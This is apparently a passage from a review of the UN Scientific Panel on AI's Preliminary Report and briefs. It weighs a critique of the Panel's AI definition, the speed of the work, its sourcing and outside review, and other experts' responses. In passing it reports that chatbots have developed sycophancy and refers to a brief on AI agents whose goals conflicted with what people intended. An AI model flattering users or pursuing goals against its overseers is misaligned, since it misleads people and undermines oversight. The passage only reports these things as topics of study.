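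Salvaggio (2026) argues in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the Panel's definition of AI hides the people who build it. The Panel describes AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act" and that "learn from experience represented by data". This description does not mention the people who design these systems or decide what they are for.

Salvaggio compares the wording with definitions from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the European Union:

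| Definition | Objectives | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "Human-defined" | Systems are "designed to operate" with it |
| OECD, 2023 | "Explicit or implicit" | Systems vary in how much they have |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "Explicit or implicit" | Systems are "designed to operate" with it |
| The Panel, 2026 | Not mentioned | Systems have varying degrees of it |

The OECD had already removed the reference to human-defined objectives by 2023, and the EU did not restore it. The Panel's main change was to leave out objectives altogether. This is odd, because the Panel's first brief is about agents whose goals conflict with what people intended. A definition that includes objectives at least prompts readers to ask who chose them.

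Salvaggio also objects, fairly, that the word "experience" makes software sound like a person. A model trained on a million eye scans has not worked in a clinic. Someone collected those scans, decided which to leave out and labelled them, and the word "experience" makes these choices easy to overlook.

The criticism is less convincing when Salvaggio extends it to much of the rest of the report, because the Panel often blames the people who make and sell AI. Salvaggio acknowledges one such passage, which calls design and deployment decisions the "primary drivers of harm". The Panel also writes that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable", that private firms make many of the decisions about training data and safeguards, and that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems.

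Some passages support Salvaggio, though. The Panel writes that "AI chatbots have developed sycophancy", a phrasing that leaves out the developers who trained the chatbots on people's preferences and then released them.

Salvaggio also says that the Panel uses language models to illustrate harms and other kinds of AI to illustrate benefits. This is partly true. AlphaFold and eye screening are not language models, while the chatbots in the section on suicide are. But the Panel also counts a language-model tool for health workers in Rwanda among the benefits, and deepfakes, one of the main harms it describes, mostly come from models that make images, audio or video.

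Salvaggio links the definition to Bengio's concern with existential risk. The report doesn't say who drafted the definition, so this is hard to establish.

The definition may also have less practical effect than Salvaggio fears. A law can define AI in one article and assign responsibility in another. The EU's definition doesn't explicitly mention developers, yet the Panel notes that providers of high-risk systems in the EU will have to report serious incidents. Still, the Panel could answer most of the objection by adding that people design AI systems, train them and set their objectives.

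### Do the deadline and the subject excuse the gaps?

The members had about three months to write the report. They called it preliminary and warned that any snapshot of such a fast-moving field "requires a commitment to revision".

The deadline is a good excuse for the lack of outside review, since reviewers need weeks to read a draft and the authors need more time to respond. It's a weaker excuse for not explaining how the Panel chose its studies, because the members only had to describe what they had already done. Checking the reference list for duplicates and obvious mismatches would have taken one person a few days.

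Calling the report "preliminary" is fair warning to anyone who reads all of it, but it doesn't much help people who hear a minister quote a single number in a speech. The UN also undercut that warning in its press release, which introduced the report as the first "global, independent scientific assessment" of AI.

The speed of the field justifies using preprints and company data. A study of a model released in April could hardly have completed journal review by June. But that speed also makes confidence ratings more useful, because readers need to know which findings might soon change. Nor does it excuse the worst citations, which are too old.

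The Panel has promised to update the report during the year, so it can easily correct these mistakes. It should mark the corrections so that a government that has already quoted a figure can see whether it has changed.

### Lighter checks on the briefs

Neither the press release nor the web page for the September brief mentions any reviewers from outside the Panel. The brief is labelled "advance unedited", but that refers to the UN's own editing and doesn't show whether outside scientists had reviewed it. The web page also gives the brief two slightly different titles.

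The Panel published the brief less than four weeks after OpenAI's full account, so some loss of scrutiny was unavoidable. The brief's narrow subject helps compensate, because outsiders can compare it with a handful of accounts of one incident, which is much easier than checking 386 references. The Panel also plans to keep earlier versions of the brief available, which will help, and it should do the same for the Preliminary Report.

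Even a brief written quickly could get some outside review. The Panel could send a draft to three or four specialists and give them 48 hours to look for mistakes. It could also ask the companies involved to correct factual errors, as long as it published their comments and kept control of the conclusions. Outside review would have been especially useful for the passages that interpret the agents' written reasoning, because Tucker and colleagues dispute that method.

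The November brief on AI capacity had no such urgent deadline, so the Panel could reasonably have taken a few more weeks if it needed the time to get outside comments.

### What other experts thought

Most published reviews focus more on the Panel's priorities and independence than on its methods. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) treats independence as a question to settle before judging the report's contents. That order makes sense for deciding how far to trust the Panel, but an independent panel can still make errors, such as citing the wrong study.

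The review from Fudan University was more favourable and highlighted the report's breadth, from core technologies to ethics. This breadth is a strength, since a government that wants one introduction to AI in medicine, farming, employment and security will find few alternatives that draw on experts from so many countries. But it also means that some subjects get only a paragraph.

Mila, which is not neutral because of its link to Bengio, was also positive about the report and presented it as an example of Mila's own commitment to "scientific rigor".

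A more mixed review in Tech Policy Press credits the Panel with addressing the political economy of AI more directly than earlier UN documents on AI governance. This praise seems deserved, because the Panel names the dominant firms and gives figures for their countries' share of computing power. But the review criticizes the Panel for treating countries' exclusion from the AI economy as the problem, and for not recommending reforms that would redistribute control over data and computing power.

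The Panel cannot recommend such reforms, but it could assess the evidence on those that governments have already tried, such as public investment in computing power. It could then report which ones gave more people control over AI, and at what cost.
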